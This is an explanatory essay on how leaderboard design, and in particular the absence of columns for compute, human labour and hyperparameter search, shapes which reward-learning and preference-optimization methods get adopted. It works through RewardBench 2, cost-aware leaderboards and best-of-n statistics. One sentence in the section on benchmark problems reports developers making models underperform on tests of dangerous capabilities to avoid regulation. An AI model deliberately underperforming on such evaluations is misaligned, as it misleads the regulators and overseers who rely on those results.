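# How leaderboard table design shapes which alignment methods get adopted

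## What a leaderboard records and what reward learning is

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks machine-learning methods or models by their scores on a benchmark. A benchmark is a set of test problems together with a metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers typically picks the benchmark as a shared way of comparing models. Each column of the table reports one quantity for every entry, and the ranking column sets the order.

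Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, use leaderboards to compare their methods. These tables report one or a few scores and usually leave out how much computing power an entry used, how many settings its makers tried, and how many hours people spent labeling data or fixing code. The choice of columns affects how laboratories train AI systems if two testable conditions hold: the omitted quantities affect which method comes out ahead, and researchers use the table to choose methods.

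### One row and the work behind it

One such table ranks reward models, which are models trained on human judgments to score how good an output or behavior is. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built the benchmark from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them written by real users of chatbots. A typical item sets one correct answer beside three wrong ones. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the item counts as a success if the correct answer has the highest. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. In the earlier *RewardBench* (2024) each prompt had only two answers, so a guesser got half of them right. The table of top models that Malik and colleagues published began with this row (the six scores after the average stand here from highest to lowest):

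| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |

The table ranks reward models by their average score. The "precise instructions" column covers rules such as answering without the letter u, and "focus" covers staying on the question. "Ties" uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and the score also depends on whether the reward model avoids strongly favoring one good answer over another.

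Even a plain average of the six columns involves a choice about weighting. The benchmark has 495 focus prompts and 102 ties prompts, so each ties prompt carries nearly five times the weight of a focus prompt. In the same table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth with 79.5, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the same series as the leader, ranked sixth with 78.4. Weighting every prompt equally gives them roughly 80.4 and 84.4, which reverses their order. Readers can recompute the scores this way because the table includes all six columns, but they can't do the same for a quantity it leaves out.

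*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Skywork AI made the model in the leading row. The team gathered 40 million pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, from more than 40 public sources. They then repeated four steps for eight rounds: train a reward model, find the human-checked pairs it gets wrong, pull similar pairs from the pool, and have language models label them, using human-checked pairs as examples. Accuracy on the human-checked pairs was their selection signal, the measurement used to decide which of several trained versions to keep. A further automatic stage left 26 million pairs for the final training, which ran on 64 Nvidia H800 chips.

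Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per judgment. That comes to very roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgments and 8,000 to 82,000 dollars. Some authors also labeled data without pay, so the dollar total understates the work.

The team also had to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training rather than learned from data. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. For their models with 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 during development and 0.000003 in the final runs, where they also raised the number of examples per step from 256 to 10,240. A leaderboard row does not show how many learning rates a team tried.

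The paper reports all of this, but in prose, and the second-place team doesn't have to report the same things in the same units. The training formula, which most readers would call the method, dates from 1952. The work left off the leaderboard also affects the score. In one experiment, annotators saw only a conversation and two answers, and their labels raised a starting model's average across benchmarks from 71.0 to 71.4. When the same annotators had search engines, other AI models and written guidelines, the average rose to 74.2.

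The paper behind a leaderboard row can be hard to find. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 1,045 leaderboards for large models. They found 195 with no link to a publication, codebase or website for the ranked models, and 644 that included scores computed elsewhere.

Leaderboards also omit most of the results that papers report. In *METALEAD*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) returned to 43 papers from which an earlier dataset had taken 295 best results, and recorded every result they could find, 3,568 in total. They write that existing leaderboards keep only the best results, which they call performance myopia. Part of the gap comes from baselines, the existing methods that a paper compares itself with, which account for 1,919 of the records. Only 840 are variants of a paper's own method. Neither total includes runs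 that a team tried but never wrote up.

### How a system learns what people want

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to collect more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score, but nobody has a formula like that for a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. Reward learning means using demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback to infer what people want, and training a system to pursue it.

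A system can learn from demonstrations by imitating what a person did in each situation. Imitation is simple, but it gives the system little way to do better than the person, and it does not help with tasks where people can recognize good work but cannot produce it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains the system on that reward.

Comparing behaviors takes less effort from people than demonstrating a task. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues had a person look at two short stretches of behavior and say which was better. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the aim as recovering the same hidden reward as inverse reinforcement learning without needing anyone to perform the task. Where a test environment has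 a built-in score function, known as the true reward, researchers can hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to check the result.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings comparisons to language models. People compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The prediction step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the score $r(x, y_1)$ to answer $y_1$ on prompt $x$, and $r(x, y_2)$ to answer $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

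$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is 7.39 / 9.04, or 82%. Adding ten to both scores leaves the probability at 82%, because only the difference between the scores matters. During training, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Here that is 0.20 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.70 if the person preferred the second. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

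The usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes answers that scored better than expected more likely, and limits how much any single update can change the model. This requires training an additional component, the value function, to estimate the expected score. Engineers normally also subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its starting version, because a model optimized too hard for the reward model's scores produces answers that score well but that people dislike.

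Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it depends on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For any given reward, the problem that PPO works toward step by step has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Solving that equation for the reward gives

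$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model, and $Z(x)$ a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, since both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains contains only the language model's own probabilities, so engineers can train it on the pairs directly.

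The constant $\beta$ is a hyperparameter that affects how much the model must change to fit the same data. In the earlier example, expressing the 82% preference requires the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be 15 higher for the better answer than for the worse one if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 3 higher if $\beta$ is 0.5. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", but a results table has no place to record tuning effort.

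People often use "RLHF" for all of these techniques. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of a wider family, preference fine-tuning, that also includes DPO. It is clearer to use "RLHF" only for training with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and "preference optimization" for training a language model on pairs of better and worse answers.

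### What it means to adopt a method

A method is adopted when people other than its inventors use it, which can happen in three ways. Researchers can use it as a baseline in their own experiments. The maintainers of a software library can make it the default, so that anyone who keeps the standard settings uses it, perhaps without thinking about the choice. A laboratory can also include it in a model's training recipe. Lambert lists the training codebases TRL and Open Instruct and the language models Tülu 2 and OLMo among the projects he has released. A default in TRL or a step in OLMo's recipe reaches everyone who uses that codebase or model.

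Citation counts measure only how often a method is used as a baseline, and only roughly, because papers also cite methods they never run. A programmer who accepts a library's default usually writes no paper, and a company that keeps its recipe private leaves no public record. A method could therefore be common in papers and rare in practice, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first *RewardBench* leaderboard either shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. This suggests that developers adopted common base models and data more than a common method. It does not show that the ranking caused the reuse, because developers would build on a good base model anyway.

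### The argument and three problems it is not

The claim that table design shapes adoption has three premises. The first is that the ranking of methods changes when someone counts quantities the table leaves out, such as compute, human effort and the search budget (how much a team searched for good hyperparameters), or holds them equal across methods. The second is that researchers adopt a method because it ranks high. The third is that different columns would therefore lead people to adopt different methods.

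Researchers can settle the first premise by rerunning the methods under equal conditions and checking whether the order holds. The second premise is about behavior, and a serious alternative explanation is that methods spread because they are easy to use. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as lowering the barrier to training on human preferences, and an engineer short of time could pick it for that reason without consulting a leaderboard. The third premise follows from the other two only if people would also look at the new columns. A table could add training cost, still sort by score, and have no effect on which methods people choose.

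Eriksson and colleagues' review of about 100 publications covers three better-known complaints about benchmarks, which are separate from this one. First, a metric can fail to measure what it is meant to. In one case they recount, an X-ray classifier seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to spot the chest drains used to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Second, test data can leak into training. In 2023 GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems posted before 5 September 2021 but failed every one posted later, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones. Third, developers can game a test by cherry-picking results, or by making a model underperform on tests of dangerous abilities to avoid regulation.

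A missing column is a problem even when the metric is sound, the test data is clean and every entrant is honest, because the order can still depend on who could afford more attempts. Better test questions, cleaner training data and stricter rules against cheating would all leave the Skywork row with the same seven numbers.

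## What a ranking rewards when cost has no column

A table sorted by score puts a method with 82 points above one with 81, whether the extra point took an afternoon of computing or a month. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses microeconomics to describe what people lose when they choose models from such a table. It is an opinion piece with no experiments of its own, and its examples come from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, but the reasoning holds for any table with a single ranking column.

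### The leaderboard as a consumer

In economics, the utility of a good is the benefit a consumer gets from it. A practitioner who picks a model for a product is a consumer of models in the ordinary sense. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the leaderboard as a consumer too, and admit that this is unorthodox because a leaderboard is inanimate. They do it because a leaderboard's order can be read as a list of preferences, with each model preferred to every model below it. With a utility function for each side, they can look for the places where the two differ. If a leaderboard served practitioners perfectly, the functions would be identical.

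The leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, while a practitioner's depends on accuracy, size, speed, energy use and anything else that matters for the job. Practitioners also differ: one may prefer a large model that is 95% accurate, another a smaller version that is 90% accurate. Nobody knows the exact shape of these utility functions, so the argument relies only on whether each factor raises or lowers them. All else equal, higher accuracy never lowers either utility, and making a model smaller, faster or more energy-efficient never lowers the practitioner's.

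When utility depends on rank, an improvement adds nothing unless it lifts a model past a competitor, but a practitioner can benefit from any gain in accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple model that counts short word sequences gets 78%, an older kind of neural network gets 81%, and the leader, which uses the much larger language model BERT, gets 92%. They argue that some people would be happy with a lightweight model at about 85%, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build one. Such a model would come second, however, so the example works only if first place brings most of the reward, which is a reasonable assumption.

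The second divergence is cost, meaning any sacrifice someone makes to use a model, including its size, energy use, training time and response time. A ranking by accuracy ignores all of these, so the top model can be useless to someone who has no way to run it. In 2020 GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, led on several tasks, but it was too large for researchers to reproduce fully, and OpenAI restricted access to it.

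The third divergence is robustness, meaning whether a model copes with misleading inputs and unfamiliar data, and whether it works equally well for different groups of people. Most leaderboards don't reward robustness, but a better test can capture it, which isn't true of cost. StereoSet, for example, ranks language models by how unbiased they are.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require entrants to report figures such as training time, model size, latency and energy use. Researchers have little reason to volunteer these figures, and a conference requirement would come too late for the many models that appear on a leaderboard first. Readers could then re-rank the models using their own weights, or filter out every model above a certain size. For a group with shared needs, such as programmers of multiplayer games, the maintainers could estimate a common utility function.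 They might ask people how much they would pay to cut latency from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or infer preferences from the models people already use, although companies seldom publish usage data.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expect such columns to encourage more efficient methods and to let poorly funded teams compete on efficiency. One of their own examples counts against this. The leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reported each model's size but did not sort by it, and most submitted models were still large. Efficient models also appeared without help from any ranking. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people already have an incentive to build efficient models, and claim only that a ranking that took efficiency into account would add to it.

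### Three methods and a price on compute

An invented example makes the disagreement concrete. Methods A, B and C train the same model on the same human feedback. They score 82, 81 and 79, and they use 2,000, 200 and 20 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Suppose a practitioner's utility is

$$U = \text{score} - \lambda \log_{10}(\text{GPU-hours})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of points the practitioner would give up to cut compute tenfold. The logarithms of 2,000, 200 and 20 are 3.30, 2.30 and 1.30, which gives

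$$U_A = 82 - 3.30\lambda, \qquad U_B = 81 - 2.30\lambda, \qquad U_C = 79 - 1.30\lambda$$

A beats B when $82 - 3.30\lambda > 81 - 2.30\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda < 1$. B beats C when $81 - 2.30\lambda > 79 - 1.30\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda < 2$. So A is best for $\lambda$ below 1, B between 1 and 2, and C above 2.

| $\lambda$ | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Best choice |
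|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.00 | 81.00 | 79.00 | A |
| 0.5 | 80.35 | 79.85 | 78.35 | A |
| 1.5 | 77.05 | 77.55 | 77.05 | B |
| 3 | 72.10 | 74.10 | 75.10 | C |

A leaderboard with no compute column shows everyone the order in the top row. Ranks also change only in whole steps, so if B's developers raise its score from 81 to 81.9, B stays in second place. But for a practitioner with $\lambda = 0.5$, that improvement raises B's utility to 80.75, above A's 80.35, and B becomes the best choice.

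Using a logarithm is also a choice. It gives the step from 20 to 200 hours the same weight as the step from 200 to 2,000, but a team that rents chips by the hour pays ten times as much for the second step. In plain hours, moving from C to B gains two points for 180 extra hours, or 90 hours per point, while moving from B to A gains one point for 1,800. A team willing to spend less than 90 GPU-hours per point should choose C, a team willing to spend more than 1,800 should choose A, and any team in between should choose B.

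Since no single $\lambda$ or formula suits everyone, the maintainers can leave both to the reader by plotting score against compute and marking the Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A, B and C are all on it. A method D that scored 80 with 400 GPU-hours would not be, because B scores higher with half the compute. Nobody who cares only about score and compute should pick D, whatever their $\lambda$, but a ranking by score would still put it third, ahead of C.

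### Training, search and inference

The GPU-hours in this example could cover three kinds of compute. Training compute produces the final model. Search compute goes to the runs that a team discards while tuning hyperparameters. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers a request.

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wrote the cost of producing a result $R$ as

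$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

where $E$ is the cost of processing one example, $D$ the size of the training dataset and $H$ the number of hyperparameter experiments. They call this a simplification, since some settings cost more to run than others and the formula ignores how many times training passes over the data. It does make the size of the search bill plain. A team that tries 50 settings multiplies its cost by roughly 50, and if it reports only the final run, it reports about 2% of what it spent. Method A's 2,000 hours could be one long run or 20 runs of 100 hours each, and those are very different methods to adopt. A second team could reuse the settings from the 20 runs and pay for only one, provided they also suit its own data.

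How much each bill matters depends on who is paying. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90% of machine-learning work. Extra search can also lower the inference bill. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) searched for settings and example prompts that kept a system that answers questions by looking up documents accurate while using less text. With GPT-3.5, the cost per task fell by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings had covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

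If two teams align the same language model, one with PPO and the other with DPO, the resulting models are the same size and cost the same per word to run. A column for inference cost would separate them only if one method taught the model to write longer answers. The methods differ in the cost of hyperparameter search and in the cost of training, which PPO's extra components increase.

### Why the unit changes the order

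Even when a table counts the right resource use, the ranking can depend on how it is measured. Dehghani and colleagues compared three common measures: parameter count, number of arithmetic operations, and speed. Their simplest case is a vision model that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The four versions below differ only in patch size.

| Patch width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Milliseconds per image |
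|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The 64-pixel version has the most parameters of the four but uses the fewest operations. It needs about 84 times fewer than the 8-pixel version and runs about 65 times faster. Larger patches require a slightly larger input layer, but they shorten the sequence the model processes from 785 items to 17.

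Parameter count measures how much a model stores, which can differ greatly from how much computation it does. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters across layers, so it does a lot of computation for its parameter count. The Switch Transformer does relatively little, because it stores many alternative blocks and sends each input through only a few of them.

Operation counts also ignore whether a chip can do the operations at once or has to wait for one to finish before starting the next. In another of Dehghani and colleagues' experiments, a 48-layer vision model and a wider, shallower one needed roughly the same number of operations, and by that measure the deep model looked clearly more efficient. But its layers have to run one after another, and when the comparison used running time in milliseconds, the wide model was not necessarily worse. Operation counts also leave out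 the time it takes to move data in and out of memory. *The Framework Tax* (2023) likewise warns that they often fail to predict real speed.

Wall-clock time has its own weakness, because it depends on the chip, the software and whatever else is running on the machine. Schwartz and colleagues therefore preferred operation counts, which laboratories with different hardware can compare. They also described operation counts as strongly correlated with running time. Dehghani and colleagues' results narrow that claim, because most cost measures agree among versions of one design but disagree between the different designs that a leaderboard is meant to compare.

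Developers can also make training appear to need little compute by lowering the learning rate early. The model then improves quickly but stalls below the level it would have reached on a longer schedule. So if method B comes within a point of method A with a tenth of the compute, B isn't necessarily more efficient, because A's developers may have tuned it only for the highest score. With settings tuned for 200 GPU-hours, A might reach 81.5 on that budget. Only scores for each method at several budgets would settle this, so Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting curves against every available cost measure.

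### What cost columns have revealed

In 2019 few researchers made efficiency their main claim. Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading AI conferences and found that 90% of those at ACL, 80% at NeurIPS and 75% at CVPR aimed to improve accuracy. Only 10% at ACL and 20% at CVPR claimed a gain in efficiency. The share at NeurIPS was higher, at 55%, because many theoretical papers there state how fast an algorithm converges. The team asked researchers to publish a "price tag" for finding, training and running each model, which would give others a figure to improve on.

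The case for doing so became stronger with AI agents, which are language models given tools and a control program so they can work through a task in several steps. An agent can raise its score by trying again. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved over 15% of its problems with 1,000 attempts at each and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of the reported progress came from such retries. They re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in a version that includes example tests for each problem. When their code fails, these agents debug it, explore alternatives or write a reflection on the error. The team compared them with a simple baseline that called the same language model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests.

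The baseline was about as accurate as the best agent, with no significant difference. Two of the agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than the baseline, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. None of the papers introducing these agents reported running cost as a headline result. Many researchers had credited the gains to planning, reflection and debugging, but the comparison left no good evidence that those techniques helped on this benchmark, though they may still help on harder problems. A cost column is therefore useful even to someone with an unlimited budget, because it helps distinguish a better method from one that only makes more attempts. Reward learning has the same problem when one method gets a larger search budget than another.

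A cost column can mislead if the benchmark works differently from real use. NovelQA tests systems on questions about whole novels, with all the questions about a book submitted together. A system that reads the entire novel therefore processes it only once, whereas real users would ask one question at a time and pay for the whole novel each time. Kapoor and colleagues compared such a system with one that retrieves only the relevant passages. The two were about equally accurate, but retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's procedure and less than a twentieth as much in realistic use.

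Much the same group then built a leaderboard that includes cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total, and plots accuracy against cost for each benchmark. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier for only one benchmark, and on average less than a third of the models were on it. On one set of web-browsing tasks, one pairing of model and control program cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. More reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on seven frontiers, but a very cheap model can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, so being there is not a recommendation.

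Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and in three when they counted tokens, the chunks of text that providers charge for. Dollar figures also go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release. In an earlier paper, the group suggested printing token counts beside dollar costs so that readers could apply current prices. The 2025 leaderboard has no column for time, because running hundreds of tests in parallel distorts the timings.

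Those prices date from September 2025. Newer benchmarks also track cost. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) cites *AI Agents That Matter* as its reason for logging the cost of every task. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots cost and time separately, with different systems on each frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is on a time frontier but is not among the four systems on the cost frontier for factual F1, a measure that combines correctness and completeness. There is still no standard for what to count. A systematic review also titled *Green AI* (2025) found that some researchers mean only the efficiency of training, while others include the whole life cycle of hardware, software and data. The RewardBench 2 table has no cost column.

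### Whether one ranking is better than many columns

A defender of the single ranking column can reply that it coordinates a field, because everyone works toward the same target, results are easy to compare, and nobody can claim to have won by choosing a favorable column. The history gives this some support, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves credit leaderboards with driving the development of more accurate models. The danger of favorable columns is also real. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart that measured cost by active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given word. On that chart, an older Mistral model, Mixtral 8x7B, appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues point out that in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B.

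That is a reason for organizers to choose the cost column and measure it themselves rather than leave it out. Coordination also helps only if the shared target is good. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

A leaderboard can also keep a single ranking and fold the costs into it. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a platform that did this, with an author of the utility argument on the team. Entrants uploaded their models, and the platform ran them all on identical hardware. It measured performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combined the five into a score:

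$$\text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_{M} w_M \cdot \frac{M(x)}{\text{AMRS}(M, \text{perf})}$$

$M(x)$ is model $x$'s value on one measure, $w_M$ is that measure's weight, and AMRS is an exchange rate that converts the measure into points of performance. To get the rate for memory, the platform sorts the models by performance, divides the difference in memory between each neighboring pair by their difference in performance, and averages the results. By default, performance has half the weight and the other four measures have an eighth each. The page re-ranks the models when users change the weights.

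With the default weights, the extra columns changed almost nothing. Across four tasks and 29 entries, ranking by Dynascore instead of performance swaps only two pairs of neighbors, and DeBERTa leads all four tasks. One of the two swaps is hard to defend. In sentiment analysis, a program that always gives the most common answer ranked above FastText, a small model that beat it by 17 points on performance, because a program that never changes its answer gets perfect scores for fairness and robustness. When Ma and colleagues shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third place, above T5, a much larger model.

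The exchange rates also depend on which models are included. For sentiment analysis, the published figures give a rate for memory of roughly 2.4 gigabytes per point. More than 60% of that comes from one pair, RoBERTa and T5, which were half a point apart in performance and almost five gigabytes apart in memory. Without T5, the rate would be about 0.7, and memory would count more than three times as much for every other model, though their order would stay the same. Ma and colleagues describe the rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

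Other ways of merging columns are also sensitive to the list of entrants, and Arrow's theorem explains why. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for merging rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter all the power, and compare any two options without regard to the others. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. In one of its examples, nine tasks rank three models, here called X, Y and Z, and a model's score is the number of times it beats another model. X and Y tie with ten wins each. Then a fourth model is added that beats X on three tasks and never beats Y. Y now has 19 wins and X has 16, although the order of X and Y is unchanged on every task.

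Zhang and Hardt measured how common such effects are. They define diversity as the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity as how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. For benchmarks that merge ranks, they added lower-ranked models. GLUE, a set of similar language tasks that averages scores, had a diversity of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst change they found reversed 11% of all pairs of models. OpenLLM, which also averages scores but mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed 54% of pairs. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average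 scores and 0.61 for those that merge ranks. Zhang and Hardt deliberately searched for disruptive changes, so ordinary updates to a table would usually move the ranking less.

Rankings by cost and by accuracy differ more than rankings by two accuracy tests do, so they should be even harder to combine. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Arrow*, using the results of 23 language models in 57 school and university subjects. They compared the models in pairs, and the model that did better on most measures won. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, which formed a circle. They found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks avoids circles, but in 44 subjects adding one model could then reverse the order of two others.

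Finding at least one circle in a subject is easy, and the same paper gives a more hopeful figure for small groups of three to five models. Voting always produced a consistent order with three accuracy measures, and did so 81% of the time with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. Gordienko and colleagues therefore advise organizers to check first whether the vote gives a consistent order, which they can then publish. If it doesn't, they can look for one model that beats all the others, and if there is none, publish a shortlist.

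Merging the columns causes all of this instability. When a table prints score and compute separately, whether method B beats method D on both depends only on B and D, and adding another method cannot change the result. However, separate columns leave A, B and C unranked against each other. A field that wants a single winner can instead cap the cost, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that some competitions already do. A wins under a cap of 2,000 GPU-hours, B under a cap of 500, and C under a cap of 50. The organizers still have to choose the cap, but entrants and readers can see what it is.

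## Hyperparameter search and the best of many runs

A cap on GPU-hours limits a team's compute, but not how many runs it can choose its best score from. Runs of the same method score differently, partly because engineers try different hyperparameters and partly by chance. The random seed, a number that starts the random number generator, affects the model's initial values and usually the order of its training data. The best score therefore tends to rise with the number of runs, even if nobody improves the method. If the leaderboard has no column for the number of runs, readers will credit that rise to the method.

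### The expected best of n runs

Suppose a team makes $n$ independent runs, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single run scores $x$ or less. The best run scores $x$ or less only if all of them do, which has probability $F(x)^n$. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) differentiates this to get the probability density of the best score, and then takes the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n f(x) F(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

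Here $f$ is the density of a single run's score. If scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral equals $\mu + c_n\sigma$, where $c_n$ depends only on the number of runs.

| Runs | $c_n$ | Expected gain over the average when $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.73 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
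| 100 | 2.51 | 5.02 |

If two equally good methods both average 75 points per run with a standard deviation of 2, a team that makes 5 runs of the first can expect a best score of about 77.3, and a team that makes 50 runs of the second can expect about 79.5. The table would show a gap of 2.2 points caused only by the number of runs. Since all 55 runs are equally likely to be the highest, the second team has a 91% chance (50 in 55) of ranking first. Each extra run adds less than the one before, and going from 50 runs to 100 adds only half a point. Unequal budgets therefore distort the comparison most when one method has had very few runs, as can happen with a baseline that a team includes only as a reference.

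Whether the 2.2-point gap would reappear in a repeat depends on why the runs differed. If they differed only in their seeds, the winning run was lucky, and retraining with new seeds would bring its average back to 75. If they differed in learning rate, the winning setting is better than average and its score would hold up, but the first team might have found an equally good setting with 45 more tries. In both cases, the gap doesn't show which method is better.

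Luck can also come from the test questions. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a model's score on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of its real performance until someone uses that score to choose the model. The winner's score is then too favorable on average, even if the data is labeled "test set". Scoring the winner on fresh data removes this bias but doesn't correct for unequal search budgets.

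### Estimating what a smaller budget would have found

A team that has already made 50 runs can estimate what 5 would have given without training anything new. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, introduced a way to do this from validation scores, meaning scores on data set aside for choosing among trained models. Sort the scores from $B$ runs so that $v_1$ is the lowest and $v_B$ the highest. The estimated best of $n$ runs is

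$$\hat{V}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \left[ \left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n \right]$$

The bracket is the probability that run $i$ is the best of $n$ draws with replacement from the $B$ runs. For five runs that scored 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80, the brackets for $n = 2$ are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 76.3. Plotting the estimate for every $n$ up to $B$ gives a curve of expected validation performance. The formula assumes independent runs, so it suits random search but not manual tuning, where an engineer picks each setting after seeing how the last one did.

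Which model scores higher can depend on how many configurations are tried. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression, so a table of best scores would put the network first. But with fewer than 10 configurations, the best logistic regression model had the higher expected accuracy. Logistic regression also took 1.56 seconds to train on a CPU, while the network took 39 seconds on a GPU.

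Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in a published comparison of two ways to use ELMo, a pretrained language model. Earlier researchers had concluded that keeping ELMo fixed was better than continuing to train it on the new task. This held for budgets between about 6 hours and a day. With 10 days, continued training did better, and with less than 2 hours it was better to leave ELMo out and use simple word vectors.

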